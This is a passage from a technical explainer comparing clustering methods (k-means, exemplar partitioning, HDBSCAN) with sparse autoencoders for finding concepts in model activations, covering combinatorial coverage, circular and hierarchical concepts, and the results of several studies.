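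If a concept is present in half of $n$ activations and adds a vector of length $\ell$, separating the two halves lowers the loss by $n\ell^2/4$. Separating a concept with three times the length therefore lowers the loss nine times as much. Splitting meaningless variation also lowers the loss, as in the earlier example of a bell-shaped cluster. If such variation has a variance above 0.39, splitting it lowers the loss more than separating a concept of length 1.

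Adding clusters helps only slowly. Suppose ten independent concepts all have a larger effect than anger, and k-means works by repeated splitting. Then it separates angry from calm reviews only within groups of reviews that already match on the other ten concepts. There are 1,024 such groups, so anger is spread over 1,024 of 2,048 clusters.

Rumbelow expects the same of Exemplar Partitioning, her method that builds regions with a distance threshold. Suppose the activation at a colour word depends mostly on the colour, less on the language of the sentence and least on the word's grammatical role. A large threshold gives one region per colour, with French and English words together. A smaller one divides each colour by language, and a still smaller one divides those regions by grammatical role. Each step adds regions, but none represents "French" or "adjective" alone. Descriptions of the regions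 can also hide the finer distinctions. If two neighbouring regions both contain the word "red" in different roles, a summary of either region will probably just mention "red". Rumbelow suggests asking what differs between neighbouring regions, but has not tested this.

She did test the splitting itself, with prompts such as "40 (blue) red", which contain a number, a background colour in brackets and a final colour. There were 300 prompts, 50 for each ordered pair of different colours from red, blue and yellow. She clustered the activations at the last token in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the adjusted Rand index between the regions and two sets of labels:

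| Regions | Agreement with the final colour | Agreement with the colour pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

With three regions, the regions depend only on the final colour. With seven, they nearly match the six pairs, and with 29, they split the pairs into smaller pieces. No setting produced a region for each background colour. In a second run, yellow appeared only in the background. No region corresponded to yellow at the coarse setting, but at the finer one yellow helped to define two regions, "yellow, then red" and "yellow, then blue".

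The distances contained more information than the labels. With three regions, the nearest exemplar always matched the final colour, the second nearest matched the background colour and the third matched the absent one. A researcher who keeps the distances to all exemplars can therefore recover a concept that the nearest region alone does not show. This worked with three colours in one fixed template but may not work with thousands of regions and many background concepts.

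### How many combinations occur?

One defense of clustering is that most combinations of concepts never occur, because concepts in text are rare and depend on one another. For example, few sentences are about both French cinema and protein folding.

Far fewer clusters are needed when concepts are rare. If each of the 20 independent concepts is present in 5% of activations instead of 50%, 92% of activations contain at most two of them. There are only $1 + 20 + 190 = 211$ such combinations, so 211 clusters would cover that 92%.

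The saving disappears as the list of concepts grows. With 1,000 independent concepts, each present in 0.5% of activations, an average activation contains five. There are 500,501 combinations of at most two concepts, but they cover only 12% of activations. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five concepts from 1,000. Dependence between concepts would reduce these numbers, but how much varies with the text and the model.

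The size of Rumbelow's dictionaries gives a rough indication for real text. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, lowering the threshold from the 4th to the 2nd percentile of distances raised the number of regions from 1,193 to 5,129, and lowering it again to the 1st percentile raised the number to 20,295. The number roughly quadrupled each time, so the method was still finding new distinctions at the smallest threshold tested on that layer. Some of these regions probably exist only because of the order in which the data was processed, and the count can't be used to tell which concepts the others combine.

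Whether each combination of concepts can have its own cluster depends on how many concepts a typical activation contains. The SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describe each activation with 64 to 256 active directions, which would rule this out if every direction were a separate concept. But the study also found that several directions often represent one concept together, so the number of concepts may be much lower.

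### What one label per token preserves

Clustering may not need to capture every concept at a token. If it captures the dominant one, the labels of many tokens together may still describe a text well.

Rumbelow tested this with a standard set of classification tasks, in which a linear classifier has to recognise properties of a text such as its topic, its sentiment or the profession of the person it describes. One classifier received the average activation of the text's tokens. The other received only the share of tokens in each region. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy as a percentage of the first's:

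| Regions | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| 203 | 82% |
| 1,193 | 85% |
| 5,129 | 89% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% |

Using only the region retained 90.5% of the accuracy of the classifier with full activations. This is a lot, given that a choice among 20,295 regions conveys about 14 bits and the activation consists of 2,304 numbers. But relative accuracy makes the loss look small. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to about 87%, so the error rate rose from about 4% to 13%.

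The test also provides little evidence about activations that contain several concepts, because the classifier can combine concepts from different tokens in a text. In a French film review, for example, one token might fall in a region for France and another in a region for anger. Regions that only identify words would also do well, since word counts are often enough to recognise a topic. Rumbelow warns that the result concerns these labels and doesn't mean that the regions preserve 90.5% of the information in the activations.

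An editing test on the RAVEL facts about places, described earlier, addresses the objection more directly. Rumbelow represented each activation by the nearest of 203 regions and the activation's strength in that region's direction. Edits scored at most 0.06 for changing the chosen fact, where 1 is perfect, and about 0.5 for leaving the other facts alone, so a single region gave almost no separate control over the facts. She didn't run this test on the finer dictionaries. They might do better, but a single region would still combine all the facts about a city.

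### Several codebooks in parallel

Another approach is to give each activation several labels, using parallel codebooks like those described earlier. Four codebooks of 32 entries, each handling five of the 20 concepts, would cover all 1,048,576 combinations.

This works only if each codebook receives the right part of the activation. In the film example, one codebook could read the first coordinate and the other the second, and two entries in each would record both country and tone. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which a model could do without changing its behaviour. The coordinates become:

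| Review | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Not French, calm | 0 | 0 |
| Not French, angry | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| French, calm | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| French, angry | 2.83 | 1.41 |

If k-means divides each column into two groups, both codebooks separate the French films from the rest, so they record the same concept twice and anger is lost again. The method therefore has to learn which directions belong together, rather than just cut an activation into blocks of coordinates. This is much of what an SAE is designed to do.

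Replacing one large codebook with more and smaller ones eventually produces an SAE with on-off strengths. Twenty codebooks with two entries each, for "present" and "absent", are equivalent to 20 directions that are either on or off, so the activation no longer belongs to one cluster. Tamkin's language model predicted text better when several smaller codebooks replaced a large one, but this doesn't show that each codebook had specialised in its own concepts.

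### Continuous concepts

Some concepts vary gradually instead of being present or absent. The days of the week are a well-known example, because language models tend to arrange them in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (a *manifold* here is a curve or curved surface) shows similar arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also moved activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so positions between two averages also affect the output.

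K-means cuts a circle into arcs. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius $r$ and there are $K$ equal arcs, each centroid lies at a distance of

$$r\,\frac{\sin(\pi/K)}{\pi/K}$$

from the middle. With seven clusters, the remaining squared error is only 6.5% of $r^2$, so the clusters are a good approximation. For days they may also be natural ones. For temperatures or years, the boundaries are arbitrary, and rotating them all by the same angle gives an equally good clustering. The labels also lose the order: "cluster 3" and "cluster 5" don't show which days are neighbours. A researcher would have to recover this from the distances between centroids. A local subspace within each cluster keeps the position along each arc, but the circle is still in pieces.

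Directions seem better suited than clusters to representing a circle, because two coordinates describe it exactly. An SAE needs three directions because its feature activations can't be negative. If these are 120 degrees apart, they can reach every point on the circle with at most two active at a time. The manifold study examined whether SAEs find compact solutions like this.

The study began with artificial data made by adding up points from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. SAEs came closest to compact solutions when they used about four active directions. With fewer, the directions mixed unrelated shapes, and with more, many overlapping directions shared the same shape, an effect the study calls *dilution*.

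The researchers also found dilution in Llama, where they trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens. Reconstructing one of the curves well required far more directions than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Each direction responded to a limited part of the curve, and neighbouring parts overlapped. For the days of the week, different directions were strongest near different days. Most SAEs had some directions that responded to a year's decade and others that responded to its last digit, and so became active every ten years.

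An SAE direction for Tuesday is therefore similar to a cluster for Tuesday, since each covers one stretch of the circle. SAEs allow these stretches to overlap, which preserves more information about position, but a researcher given a list of separately described directions or clusters must still discover that they form a circle.

To put the pieces together again, the study used the Ising model from physics. Let $s_i$ be 1 if direction $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

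$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often direction $i$ is active overall. The number $J_{ij}$ is positive if two directions tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other directions. Pieces of one curve should have strong connections, whether positive or negative. In a test with nine directions, three each for days, colours and temperatures, grouping the directions by these connections recovered the three groups, but grouping them by similarity did not. Applied to a whole SAE, the method also found an unexpected group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements.

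The researchers call this a workaround, because directions that respond to several things blur the groups. It also doesn't transfer directly to hard clusters. Each activation belongs to exactly one cluster, so any two clusters are mutually exclusive, whether or not they lie on the same curve.

### Hierarchies

One concept can also contain another. A hen is a chicken and a chicken is a bird, so one activation should count as an example of all three. K-means with a single number of clusters puts each activation in only one cluster, so it can capture only one of these levels for that activation. If hens get their own cluster, the cluster for birds contains only the other birds.

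Hierarchical clustering avoids this, because every member of a small cluster also belongs to the larger clusters that contain it. But each cluster has only one parent, so a tree does not suit concepts that overlap without one containing the other. In the film example, the tree first separates French films from the others and then divides each branch by tone, so anger appears in two distant places.

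SAEs have a problem similar to that of the hens. Suppose a direction $p$ represents tennis, and a racket adds a perpendicular direction $q$. Representing $p + q$ with two active directions gives an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, while a single direction halfway between them gives only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The SAE can therefore learn a combined direction for "tennis with a racket" and leave "tennis" inactive whenever a racket is present. This is called *absorption*, and it makes the "tennis" direction unreliable because that direction now represents only tennis without a racket.

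In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in six types of SAE trained on the activations of three image encoders. For most types, they treated a general direction as the parent of a specific one if the parent was usually active whenever the child was. They then measured whether the child covered a narrower range of images than its parent, whether children of the same parent were similar, and how the strengths of parent and child varied together.

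Even a standard SAE contained many sensible groups. About a third of its directions fitted into a hierarchy, usually with just two levels. On activations from the image encoder CLIP, only 80 of its directions were at the third level or deeper, compared with 1,147 for an SAE trained to reconstruct each activation at several levels of sparsity at once. In one of the latter's hierarchies, chickens came under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs came under chickens. In another, swimming pools and billiard tables came under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from images with captions.

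Absorption remained in all the SAE types that produced usable hierarchies. Besides the all-or-nothing form, Grandien and colleagues describe a softer one, in which the general direction stays active but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. Building the hierarchy into the SAE didn't solve the problem. One type had a fixed structure of 361 general directions with 16 specific ones each, which guaranteed that general and specific directions were active together, but the directions meant to be specific were usually no narrower than the general ones above them. These results come from image models and use similarity between image vectors in place of human judgement, so they may not carry over to language models.

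### The range between clustering and SAEs

K-means and SAEs differ in how many vectors from their learned lists they use at a time and whether the strengths can vary:

| Method | Active vectors | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | Fixed |
| SAE with one active direction | 1 | Variable |
| Parallel codebooks | 1 per codebook | Fixed |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 1 centre and its local directions | Fixed for the centre, variable for the directions |
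| Ordinary SAE | Several, often dozens | Variable |

An SAE with one active direction is itself a clustering method. If $d$ is a direction of length one, the best strength for an activation $x$ is $\max(x \cdot d, 0)$. When $x \cdot d$ is positive, the remaining squared error is

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 - (x\cdot d)^2.$$

When only one direction can be active, the best one is the direction with the highest cosine similarity to $x$. An SAE's encoder only approximates this choice. The points (1, 1) and (10, 10) always belong to the same group because they lie in the same direction, while k-means may well separate them. The number of possible descriptions grows quickly as more directions are allowed to be active. With a list of 1,000 directions, one active direction gives 1,000 groups, and three give about 166 million combinations.

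*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses SAEs near the clustering end of this range to study language models that write out their reasoning before answering. It averages the activations within each sentence and trains SAEs with only 5 to 50 directions, assuming that a sentence contains one to three kinds of reasoning step. The paper calls this "a subspace clustering method". A language model then named each category from example sentences. Between 10 and 20 categories were enough for most of the gain in quality, and for one model, 14 of 15 categories matched a human-written label.

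A later experiment in the study used a hard assignment, keeping only the most active category at each token. An ordinary model was steered with one vector per category, at tokens where its output differed from the reasoning model's. For reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy on mathematics problems, so a single label can be useful if the categories are few and rarely overlap. For models trained on another model's written reasoning, steering recovered only 11%, which the study attributes to the steering vectors rather than the categories. The study's main experiments compare SAEs of different sizes, so they don't show whether k-means would have found equally good categories.

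SAEs and clustering tend to find different units when each produces many of them. Rumbelow compared the means of her 20,295 regions with about 16,000 SAE directions, using the tokens that scored highest for each. Only 11% of the regions had a close match among the SAE directions, and 7% of the SAE directions had one among the regions. This doesn't show which units are better, since one concept may correspond to several regions or several SAE directions.

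### A direct comparison

*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares clustering and SAEs as ways to find unlabelled concepts in image classifiers. The classifiers were trained to recognise broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables", and represent each concept by its own vector. These vectors also contain finer distinctions, such as onions and carrots, for which the classifiers had no labels. The paper searches for these distinctions with an SAE and, separately, with a clustering method that chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score.

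They then trained new classifiers with the discovered concepts and compared the predictions with labels they had held back. The table gives the average AUROC:

| Images | Clustering | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Simple shapes | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Birds | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Only the difference for birds is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The results for digits and kitchens follow the pattern expected from the combinatorial objection, but the differences are too small to confirm it. Exclusive clusters fit digits because a digit can't be both a 6 and a 7, whereas a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, and the SAE scored slightly higher on kitchens.

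The scores are not strictly comparable because the two averages may cover different concepts. For the SAE, Hill and colleagues matched each known concept to its best-matching direction and left out concepts without a good match. For clustering, they matched each cluster to its best-matching concept and merged duplicates. Clustering also required more computation, because it had to run once for every possible number of clusters.

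The set-up also helped clustering because training each vector to represent one broad concept had already removed much of the unrelated variation that hides weak concepts in an ordinary activation. A practical compromise might be to isolate the part of an activation that concerns one topic and cluster only that part, but here isolating it required human labels.

### Clustering the directions of an SAE

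Researchers can also combine the two methods in the opposite order. An SAE first divides each activation into several directions, and a clustering method then groups similar directions. An activation can have active directions in many groups, so the clustering method doesn't need a separate cluster for each combination of concepts.

The informal post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* tries this on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using cosine similarity. One group in GPT-2 contained 17 directions for points of the compass, including four for "north" and five for "west". Another contained the days of the week and "yesterday", which formed a curve in a two-dimensional plot, as in earlier studies. In a third group, automatic descriptions of individual directions mentioned punctuation, spatial relationships or sesame seeds, but the directions together were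 clearly about cooking. Grouping directions can therefore correct misleading descriptions as well as bring together the parts of a concept.

HDBSCAN left most directions ungrouped. It classed over 90% of the directions for Gemma as noise, and even in the best layer of GPT-2 it grouped only about 35%. According to the manifold study, this may be because directions that together represent one curve can be almost perpendicular, which makes similarity a poor guide to which ones belong together. The study's similarity test failed on the days of the week, although the clustering in the post had grouped them successfully in another model. The post presents selected examples and the manifold study tested only nine directions, so it is unclear how often the directions for one concept are close enough together for clustering to find them.
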